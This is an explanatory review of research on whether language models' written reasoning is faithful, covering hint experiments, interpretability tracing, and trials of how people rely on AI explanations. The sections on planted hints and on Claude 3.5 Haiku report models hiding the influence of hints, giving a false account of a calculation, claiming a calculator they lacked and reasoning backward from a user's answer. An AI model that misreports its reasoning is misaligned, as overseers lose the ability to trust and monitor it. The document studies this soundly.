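If a model writes 42 in its reasoning and then adds 7 to get 49, a researcher can change the 42 to 52 and let the model continue. If it answers 59, it was relying on the written number. An answer of 49 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the number or spotted the mistake. Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic ran tests of this kind for *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the written reasoning short, inserted errors and reworded steps, and found that answers depended on the reasoning much more for some tasks than for others.

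Training also affects whether written reasoning is a true trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) notes that asking an ordinary language model to think out loud moves more of the relevant computation into words. But training pushes those words to look helpful and harmless, just like the rest of the model's output. Developers train newer "reasoning models" to work through problems in a long chain before answering. This encourages useful steps in the chain, but rewarding correct answers does not reward the model for describing accurately how it reached them.

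One method makes part of the trace true by design. The model translates the question into a short computer program, and an ordinary computer runs it to get the answer. Anyone can then check how the answer followed from the program, though not why the model wrote that program. This would work for calculating what share of Marta's income her repayments would take, but not for deciding whether a recent move should count against her, because nobody has a formula for that.

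### Planting a hint

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues ran the experiment that most later studies copy. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions and added a cue favouring a particular answer. In one version, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt was (A). In another, the user suggested an answer. Accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models' written reasoning almost never mentioned the cue.

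One question asked whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting from "outside the eighteen" was plausible. Without the pattern, a model correctly reasoned that the phrase refers to the eighteen-yard box. When the pattern favoured "implausible", the model wrote that the phrase probably came from American football or golf. The second chain is wrong, but it gives a reader no reason to suspect that the position of earlier answers caused the mistake.

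Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) extended the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39 percent of the time. Reasoning that left the hint out tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models wrote that they saw no hints in a question while demonstrably using one.

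### Rates for twelve newer models

Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment on twelve reasoning models, including several released in late 2025 and early 2026. He used 498 questions, some covering 57 academic subjects and others on graduate-level science. For each question and model, the procedure was as follows:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
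3. Keep the case only if the answer has changed to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain acknowledges the hint.

Two of the hints were claims that a Stanford professor favoured the option and that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Three others placed the option in a supposed answer key, in an automatic grader's data, or in a database that someone had entered without permission. The sixth only moved the option to first place, and Young left this hint out of the rates because it rarely changed an answer.

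The faithfulness rate is the number of cases that pass step 4 divided by the number that pass step 3. If a hint changes 300 answers and 75 of the chains acknowledge it, the rate is 25 percent. Young measured it in two ways. In the first, the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. In the second, a program searched for telltale phrases such as "the professor said", and a panel of three language models judged the chains where it found none.

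| Model | Rate according to Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Rate according to phrases and panel (%) | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9 | 97.6 | +7.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9 | 94.7 | +9.8 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0 | 71.9 | −9.1 |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 75.3 | 96.0 | +20.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8 | 94.8 | +20.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73.1 | 91.2 | +18.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3 | 98.9 | +30.6 |
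| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 62.8 | 75.1 | +12.3 |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 60.9 | 67.4 | +6.5 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 56.9 | 80.2 | +23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3 | 66.5 | +10.2 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7 | 37.1 | −2.6 |

Over all 10,276 cases, the first method gives 69.7 percent and the second 82.6 percent. The gap is widest for the professor hint, at 53.9 percent against 97.3 percent. A chain that mentions the professor, then argues for the same answer on other grounds, passes the phrase test but may fail the stricter one. The methods also rank models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first by one and seventh by the other. Nobody labelled a sample of chains by hand to check which method was more accurate.

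DeepSeek-R1 now has three reported faithfulness rates, 39, 74.8 and 94.8 percent. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed between the studies. A faithfulness rate therefore depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model, so a buyer shouldn't compare rates from different studies. Within Young's study, the number of parameters a model used for each token barely predicted its rate.

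The type of hint mattered more. By the stricter method, chains acknowledged the improper database access in 79.4 percent of cases but the supposed earlier conversation in only 35.5 percent. Young also cites a study by Cornish and Rogers of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, in which the model's chains acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. All of Young's hints pointed to wrong answers, so his rates may be a poor guide to how often chains acknowledge helpful hints.

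### What the hint rates measure

Some of the cases that Young counts as hidden influence may be accidents. Any added sentence can disturb a model enough to change its answer, sometimes to the hinted one by chance. The earlier-conversation hint changed 650 answers in 5,976 attempts, or about 11 percent. If 3 percent of the attempts would have ended on the hinted option anyway, about 180 of the 650 cases would be accidents. If none of those chains mentioned the hint, removing them would raise the share of chains that mention it from 35.5 to about 49 percent.

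The faithfulness rates also don't account for how often hints change answers. Qwen3.5-27B has a much better rate than Seed-1.6-Flash, but hints changed its answers twice as often, 44.6 percent of the time compared with 22.4 percent. Multiplying each figure by the model's share of unfaithful chains shows that, in both models, a hint changed the answer without acknowledgement on roughly one hinted question in seven. For avoiding hidden influences, this number matters at least as much as the faithfulness rate.

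People who see only the final answer learn much less than people who see the chain. In a rough keyword count, words connected with the hint appeared in about 87.5 percent of the chains but only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed them. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, but the prompt could also explain it. It asked the model to select one option, and a short reply that names an option need not mention a professor. Still, a bank that kept only the answer would lose most of this evidence.

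Planted hints are artificial, and a model might be more faithful when nobody is trying to mislead it. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) therefore looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. If a model answers "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when asked whether the second is longer than the first, at least one answer is wrong. If it also changes its line of argument to reach "yes" both times, the arguments probably did not produce the answers. The paper found such behaviour. Reasoning models were generally more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

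### How a model added 36 and 59

All these experiments infer what happened inside the model from what it wrote. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, instead looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Single units in such a network are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks, so the researchers trained a substitute that does roughly the same work as part of the network, using 30 million features similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, they then traced which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer, and drew the result as an attribution graph.

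The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. The researchers tested this hypothesis by changing activity in the original. For example, when the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph included features for Texas. After the researchers suppressed those features and activated ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin".

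For 36 + 59, the graph showed two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, with a feature that works like an entry in a memorised table and gives a last digit of 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers made a graph for this conversation too, working back from the 95. They found the same features as before, which showed a different method from the one the model had described.

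The researchers also confirmed, on a different prompt, that the last-digit feature helps the model add. The feature was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. This is good evidence about what the feature does, but they didn't report the same swap in the conversation where the model explained itself.

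Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because training shaped the model's internal arithmetic to get sums right, while the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data. Its reply resembles the reports of Nisbett and Wilson's participants, who seemed to draw on general ideas about what would plausibly have influenced them.

However, the researchers had told the model to answer in one word, so the explanation came after the 95 and can't have helped to produce it. If the model had written the steps first, it might have used the carried 1. The example therefore shows that a model can misreport a calculation it has already done, but not that steps written before an answer are false.

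### A real calculation, a guess and a backward argument

Lindsey and colleagues also examined reasoning the model wrote before giving its answer. Part of one problem was to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed the model computing the square root of 64, as it had written. The model still got 8 when the researchers changed the answer suggested by the user.

Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation. In a third version, the user claimed to have worked out a final answer of 4. The step after finding the cosine was to multiply it by 5, and the graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. (In radians, the cosine is about 0.755.) When the researchers suggested a different answer,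 the model's written reasoning changed to reach it.

That chain was partly fabricated. The model did use the written 0.8 in its next step, but it had derived that number from the answer the number was supposed to support. An ordinary hint experiment would have shown that the user's suggestion influenced the model, and the graph also showed how. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 and for division moved the model away from 0.8, as expected from the graph.

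The method leaves several parts of the network unexplained. The most important is attention, the mechanism that moves information from one word to another. The method takes the pattern of attention as given, so it can show what the model did with the user's 4 but not why it drew on that 4. The substitute also fails to reproduce some of the original's activity. The researchers add the missing activity to the graph as error terms, which nobody can interpret and which could hide a calculation. They say the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from the successes.

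### Steps that a model could put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026), from another Anthropic team, describes a way to look for reasoning steps that a model doesn't write down. For each token in the model's vocabulary, the team found the pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. They then measured how strongly these patterns were present partway through a run, which gave them a list of words the model was ready to use, even if it never wrote them.

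Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49 to the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps. In the list, 21 reached the top first, followed by 42 in later layers and then 49. Written reasoning that read "21, then 42, so 49" would have accurately described this calculation, but the model did not need to write it.

The words in the list also affect the answer. When a model is asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the list although the word is in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70 percent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

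Much of what a model does bypasses these patterns. In one test, a model continued a text whose lines were about 46 characters long and broke its own line in roughly the right place, but no number appeared in the list. When the researchers asked for the line length, numbers did appear, and the model answered 46. They then swapped the patterns for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties. The model now reported 65, but the same swap did not move the line break in the continuation task. The model used the line length by one route to report it and by another to break the line, so its report could be wrong while its behaviour was right.

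The most direct evidence about written reasoning comes from an experiment that suppressed the strongest of these patterns throughout a model's middle layers. This lowered the model's scores on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered at once. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the written steps hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to carry internally, which would make those steps part of the calculation.

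The patterns are an incomplete guide because they cover only concepts that a single token can express and are mostly unreadable in the first third of the network. Swaps also worked poorly for small numbers in some tests, either because the model handles those numbers elsewhere or because the method misses them. The main results concern Anthropic's own models. Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example on an open model, which is useful but much less than a full replication. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* They had discussed it with one of its authors while the paper was still changing, partly in response to their questions.

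### Whether an unfaithful chain is still useful

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that chains of thought are "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". The experiments support both claims. Researchers established without any written chain that a model went from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and in the calculator example the written chain contained a false claim about how the model got its answer.

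*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a doctor might order a blood test after a colleague suggests anaemia, see a low count and make the diagnosis. If her notes cite the count but not the colleague's suggestion, they are incomplete but correctly state what convinced her. If she would have diagnosed anaemia whatever the count, the notes are misleading. A hint experiment records the same omission in both cases, so it cannot distinguish them. A researcher could do so by changing the count and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

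This is a fair criticism of treating every omission as a false account, but it offers less reassurance to someone who wants to contest a decision. If another customer's phone bill tipped the decision against Marta, a chain of thought that discussed only her income and card balance could be entirely true and still leave out the one fact she needed.

Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gave a different argument that chains of thought can be informative in a 2025 post, *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*. The hints in earlier experiments were so easy that a model could use them without writing anything about them. When METR made the hints hard enough that a model had to work something out to use them, the chains nearly always showed the work. For example, a hint might give the answer's position in the list as the remainder when 37 × 14 is divided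 by 4. A model that can't calculate this without writing has to write down something like 518, and then 2.

The two positions are compatible, since Barez and colleagues deny that a chain is enough by itself and METR claims only that it often contains useful evidence. But METR's argument depends on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Opus 4.5 can already do three steps of arithmetic this way, and as models improve, they may need to write out their reasoning for fewer tasks. Developers use the word "monitorability" for how well an observer can detect important behaviour from a model's chain. OpenAI's *Safety overview*, published on 3 September 2026, reports that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

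Marta's bank could still learn something from imperfect chains. Suppose, with invented figures, that a missed payment decides 20 percent of refusals, and that the chain cites one as a reason in 70 percent of those refusals and 5 percent of the others. The chance that a missed payment decided a refusal is then 78 percent if the chain cites one and about 7 percent if it doesn't. An auditor could use the chains to choose which files to open first, but clearing every file whose chain doesn't cite a missed payment would miss 30 percent of the cases in which a missed payment was decisive.

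The bank could remove the phone bill from Marta's own file and run the model again. A language model's output can vary by chance, so the bank would need to run both versions many times. If the model refused her in 90 of 100 runs with the bill and 15 of 100 without it, the bill affected the decision, whether or not the written reasoning mentioned it.

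## Trials and surveys of people who receive machine explanations

Banks and hospitals often use a model to advise a person who makes the final decision. Suppose the model at Marta's bank advises a loan officer to refuse her application and gives reasons. Even if those reasons are faithful, they improve the officer's decisions only if the officer accepts more good advice or rejects more bad advice than without them. Researchers have run many trials to test whether explanations do this. Other researchers have surveyed the public about how much they want explanations, which is a separate question.

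### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Suppose the officer gets advice on 100 applications, and the advice is right for 80 of them and wrong for 20. She might respond like this:

| | She accepts the advice | She rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right (80) | 60 good decisions | 20 mistakes (under-reliance) |
| Advice is wrong (20) | 10 mistakes (over-reliance) | 10 good decisions |

She makes 70 good decisions. If the bank adds explanations and she becomes 15 percentage points more likely to accept both right and wrong recommendations, she accepts 72 of the 80 right ones and 13 of the 20 wrong ones, which gives 79 good decisions. Her accuracy rises by 9 points only because she accepts more recommendations. She would have made 80 good decisions by accepting them all.

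If explanations raise the rates at which people accept right and wrong advice by the same amount d, accuracy on yes-or-no decisions changes by d × (2a − 1), where a is the share of advice that is right. The change is positive for any model that is right more than half the time. A trial that reports only overall accuracy can therefore make explanations look useful even if they don't help people spot mistakes.

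### Seeing inside a simple model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that multiplied each input by a fixed number and added up the results. Some saw this formula, and others saw only the model's prediction. The model used either two or eight inputs, but both versions gave the same prediction for nearly all the apartments, so only the presentation differed.

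In the first experiment, people who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, but they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate on ordinary apartments, where it was better than they were.

The researchers also included apartments that the model priced badly. It added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The researchers had invented that apartment, so it had no true price, but they also used a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who saw the formula estimated its price less accurately than people who saw a black box, and people with no model did best.

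A second experiment, with prices closer to the American average, gave much the same results. In the third, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, the harm from seeing the formula almost disappeared among people who saw a note pointing out that the apartment's layout was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula gave people so much to read that they overlooked the bathrooms.

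This is some evidence against the view that a readable model lets people catch its errors. But the participants were not professional valuers, and in the first two experiments their pay did not depend on how well they did. Someone who used the same formula every day would have less to take in. The experiments also did not test whether a formula helps someone find a mistake in her own file, as Marta would want to do.

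### Explanations and team accuracy

By 2020 many studies had reported that people decide better with explained advice from a model than alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the model alone would have done better still in these studies. In the apartment-price experiments, for example, people's average error was $331,000 alone and $232,000 with the model, while the model's own error was $200,000.

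Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test. Everyone who got advice also saw how confident the model was, and some of them also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation used LIME to highlight the words that had most influenced the model.

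People working alone were right on 82 percent of beer reviews, and the model was right on 84 percent. People who saw the model's advice and its confidence were right 89 percent of the time. When they also saw highlighted words, they were right 88 percent of the time, which was not a significant change. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. Some participants saw phrases that a researcher had picked by hand as the most convincing, but these did not significantly improve accuracy on reviews either.

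The averages combine opposite effects. When the model was wrong about a beer review or a logic question, people who saw an explanation of its answer did worse than people who saw only its confidence, but on book reviews they did better. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could easily see the model's mistakes about books and learned to rely on it less.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the results. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95 percent interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Explanations made no significant difference to either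 comparison, and neither did showing the model's confidence.

Whether the person or the model was better at the task mattered much more. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, the model was right 73 percent of the time at each of two tasks. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the model, which was worse than the model alone. When identifying birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the model.

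This meta-analysis mostly compares experiments that provided explanations with experiments that didn't and used different tasks, so it could miss a modest benefit. It also covers few experiments with language models. In *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, Haag (2026) pooled studies with 4,589 participants to compare decisions people made with explained advice to decisions they made unaided. That comparison can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice.

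### Clinicians with accurate and biased advice

American regulators have asked developers to make medical AI transparent so that clinicians can review its reasoning. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians would catch a biased model through such a review. In the study, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants were given written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

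Each clinician assessed two cases alone, three with advice from a standard model, and three with advice from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that assigned a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmap therefore had good reason to ignore the advice.

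The clinicians were right 73.0 percent of the time on their own. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The intervals around these two gains (0.5 to 5.2 and 2.0 to 6.9) overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them. Without heatmaps, this loss was about four times the gain from the standard model, and adding heatmaps reduced it only slightly.

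When the advice was biased, the estimated benefit of the heatmaps was 2.3 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. The trial therefore gives no good evidence that heatmaps helped, but it doesn't rule out that they prevented over half of the harm. The trial also used vignettes, whereas a clinician on a ward can examine the patient, order another test or ask a colleague, and may notice over several months that a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in old people. She may also be busier and spend less time looking at the heatmap. A vignette trial can't show which of these differences matters more.

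Other medical studies are more favourable, but some could not have detected over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explained advice, but all the advice in the study was correct. The study therefore covered only the first row of the loan officer's table, where following the advice more often always improves accuracy.

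*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 systematic review, rated only eight of its studies, about 16 percent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Working alone, they were right 82.5 percent of the time. Their accuracy rose to 87.7 percent with the model's prediction and to 88.5 percent when they also saw a heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant. As with the beer reviews, this suggests that most of the benefit comes from the model's advice.

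### Explanations from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked, and the explanation can be fluent even when the answer is wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They picked questions that most people get wrong. Participants saw answers from a fictional model called Theta, half of which were wrong. Some answers came with a paragraph of explanation, links to sources, or both.

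In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 people to judge the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1's answers to science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had too little training to solve the problems reliably. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either the model's chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument for the answer that another model wrote afterwards, or arguments for and against the answer.

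The table shows how often people in the two studies accepted right and wrong answers. If an explanation helps people tell the two apart, they should accept more right answers, fewer wrong ones, or both.

| Study | What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Nothing | 67.2 | 78.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation | 78.2 | 82.8 |
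| Kim and colleagues | Sources | 73.4 | 68.2 |
| Kim and colleagues | Explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 |
| Palod and colleagues | Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 |
| Palod and colleagues | Chain of thought | 75.0 | 54.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Summary of the chain | 66.0 | 51.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 |
| Palod and colleagues | Arguments on both sides | 67.7 | 46.9 |

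In the study by Kim and colleagues, explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. When sources were available, people opened one only about a quarter of the time. Some participants said they changed their answer when a source contradicted the AI, but others said merely seeing links made an answer seem more credible.

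Explanations raised accuracy by 11.0 points when Theta was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when Theta was wrong. Sources raised it by 6.2 points when Theta was right and by 10.0 points when it was wrong. On these figures, explanations alone would produce more correct decisions than sources alone if the model were right more than about 75 percent of the time. They would still produce more over-reliance, which could matter more than average accuracy if the mistakes were dangerous.

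Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't support this well, since people who saw the chains accepted many more right answers but no more wrong ones. Overall, they judged 60.4 percent of the answers correctly, the same as people who saw arguments on both sides. The results for the argument written afterwards fit the conclusion better, because it raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers.

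Each group had only 25 people, so each percentage rests on about 100 judgements and has a margin of error of at least 10 points. The drop from 54.2 to 46.9 percent for two-sided arguments could be due to chance. Two-sided explanations are still worth a larger trial, since a bank could easily add the best case for lending to its model's case against it. Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar by highlighting words for and against the model's answer, and found no significant gain in overall accuracy.

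### When explanations help

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person check whether the advice is right. This would account for many of the results above. A heatmap over the lungs doesn't show whether the patient has pneumonia, but a link to population figures can answer the question about Brazil.

It would also explain why Kim and colleagues found less over-reliance when Theta's explanation contradicted itself. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Anyone who compares the numbers can see that Brazil has about half. But only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not assigned the contradictions at random, so those three questions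 may have differed from the others in other ways.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea directly in 2023 by asking people to solve mazes with an AI's advice. When a maze was hard, showing the AI's proposed path reduced over-reliance, because checking whether a path hits a wall is much easier than finding a way through. Unlike with a maze, no explanation of Marta's loan decision lets an officer check today whether she will repay, but one that cites a missed payment lets the officer check whether she missed it.

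People may also need to find out afterwards whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro's meta-analysis and found that participants were told the correct answers as they went along in only ten. People who got both explanations and this feedback tended to do better with the AI than either did alone (g = 0.30), while those who got explanations without feedback tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31).

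The first estimate rests on 24 results and has an interval from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. Berger and colleagues point out that none of the studies varied feedback at random. The pattern also doesn't show that the explanations were responsible. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, participants learned after every review whether they had been right. On beer reviews they did better than either people or the model alone, but they did just as well when they saw only the model's confidence, without an explanation.

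Loan officers wait years to learn whether a borrower has repaid, and they never learn whether an applicant they refused would have repaid. A bank could train them on old loans with known outcomes, showing them the model's advice and its reasons first and the result afterwards, but it would still have no results for the applicants it had refused.

Explanations can also help people judge their own ability. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made a series of predictions and could delegate any of them to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI generally worked became better at judging how well they could do the task themselves, so they delegated more often and more effectively. Using explanations this way, rather than to check a single piece of advice, may suit a bank that has to decide which applications need an officer.

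*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* found that AI explanations could help people even when the AI's answer was wrong. On some tasks about radiology reports, both the AI and people working without it gave the wrong answer, but people switched to the right one after seeing the AI's explanation. They may have found useful information in the explanation while rejecting its conclusion. The participants were lay readers, so the benefit may be smaller for radiologists, who already know much of what such an explanation could teach.

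### Liking an explanation

People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it helps them. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well Theta justified its answers. When they saw an explanation without sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones.

Palod and colleagues asked participants whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. Participants said yes 83.0 percent of the time for the argument that a different model wrote afterwards, but only 56.5 percent of the time for the chain of thought that the answering model wrote while reaching its answer. Half of all the answers were right. When participants found a chain of thought helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 percent of the time and correctly judged whether it was right 55.8 percent of the time. When they found the chain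 unhelpful, they judged correctly 66.7 percent of the time.

Many evaluations nevertheless collect only ratings. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) compared two kinds of explanation in a system for spotting fake reviews, those from a language model and those that highlighted words. People preferred the language model's explanations on all six measures, especially for being satisfying and understandable. A company choosing between the two designs might want to know this, but it would also have to test which one helped people spot more fakes.

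### Choosing between accuracy and explanation

In surveys, how much people want an explanation depends on the decision and on how much accuracy they would lose by getting one. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues organised two citizens' juries in Britain for *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021). In each, 18 members of the public spent five days learning about the subject, discussing it and voting. The jurors chose among three AI systems with different levels of accuracy and explainability in four settings: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and dealing with offenders.

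The jurors favoured accuracy in the two medical settings, but in recruitment and criminal justice they valued explainability as much as accuracy or more. A rejected job applicant can use an explanation to prepare for the next application, while someone having a stroke mainly needs the right diagnosis. Jurors who favoured accuracy pointed to the effect of wrong decisions on people's lives and to more efficient services. Those who favoured explainability thought it would help people improve their prospects and make biases easier to find and correct.

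By this reasoning, jurors would probably have wanted Marta to get an explanation, although neither jury considered loans. The two juries had only 36 members in total, too few for their votes to be a reliable estimate of British opinion. The juries' advantage over a survey is that their members had time to hear evidence and change their minds.

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. People generally wanted AI decisions to be explainable, especially when the stakes were high or the AI was distributing something scarce. In one study, participants used a slider to trade explainability against accuracy in five applications of AI, and they prioritized accuracy when stakes were high or resources were scarce.

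These answers are consistent. Someone whose life depends on a decision may care more than usual about understanding it, and care even more that it is right. But participants read in the instructions that a more accurate AI is often less explainable in practice. For loan files and other tables of data, a readable model is often as accurate as a black box, or nearly so, and many people may therefore never face the choice on the slider.

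The wording of a question also affects the answers. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey of about 4,000 British adults. Only about one in ten chose the statement that an accurate decision matters more than an explanation. Other options were that explanations should sometimes or always come first, or that people should make the decisions and explain them. The survey asked about AI decisions in general, so respondents did not have to imagine a particular patient whom a less accurate system might harm.

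The trials do not show that people are wrong to want explanations, although wanting them is not evidence that they improve decisions. The trials tested people who use advice to make a decision or answer a question, whereas the surveys mostly concern people like Marta, who have to live with decisions that others have made and may believe they have a right to know the reasons. Researchers could test whether explanations help people in Marta's position by giving participants refusal letters based on files with planted errors and counting how many find the error with each kind of letter.

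## Case reports of opaque and traceable systems in use

Investigators have assessed how well some of the predictive systems used by hospitals, governments and technology companies performed. Traceable systems can fail too, although critics often blame failures on opacity. A formula that anyone can follow led the Australian government to demand money unlawfully from more than 400,000 people. An opaque neural network, meanwhile, has done well in a large medical trial.

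### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks made the most accurate predictions, with an AUC of 0.86 on one set of patients, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients, for reasons that Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*.

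Another method in the project produced readable rules. One rule was that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent people with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked very well. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have taken away the treatment that was keeping these patients alive.

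The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, but they didn't know what else the networks had learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have received prompt treatment, which would have made them look safe to send home. They chose logistic regression instead because they could see and change the weight it gave to asthma.

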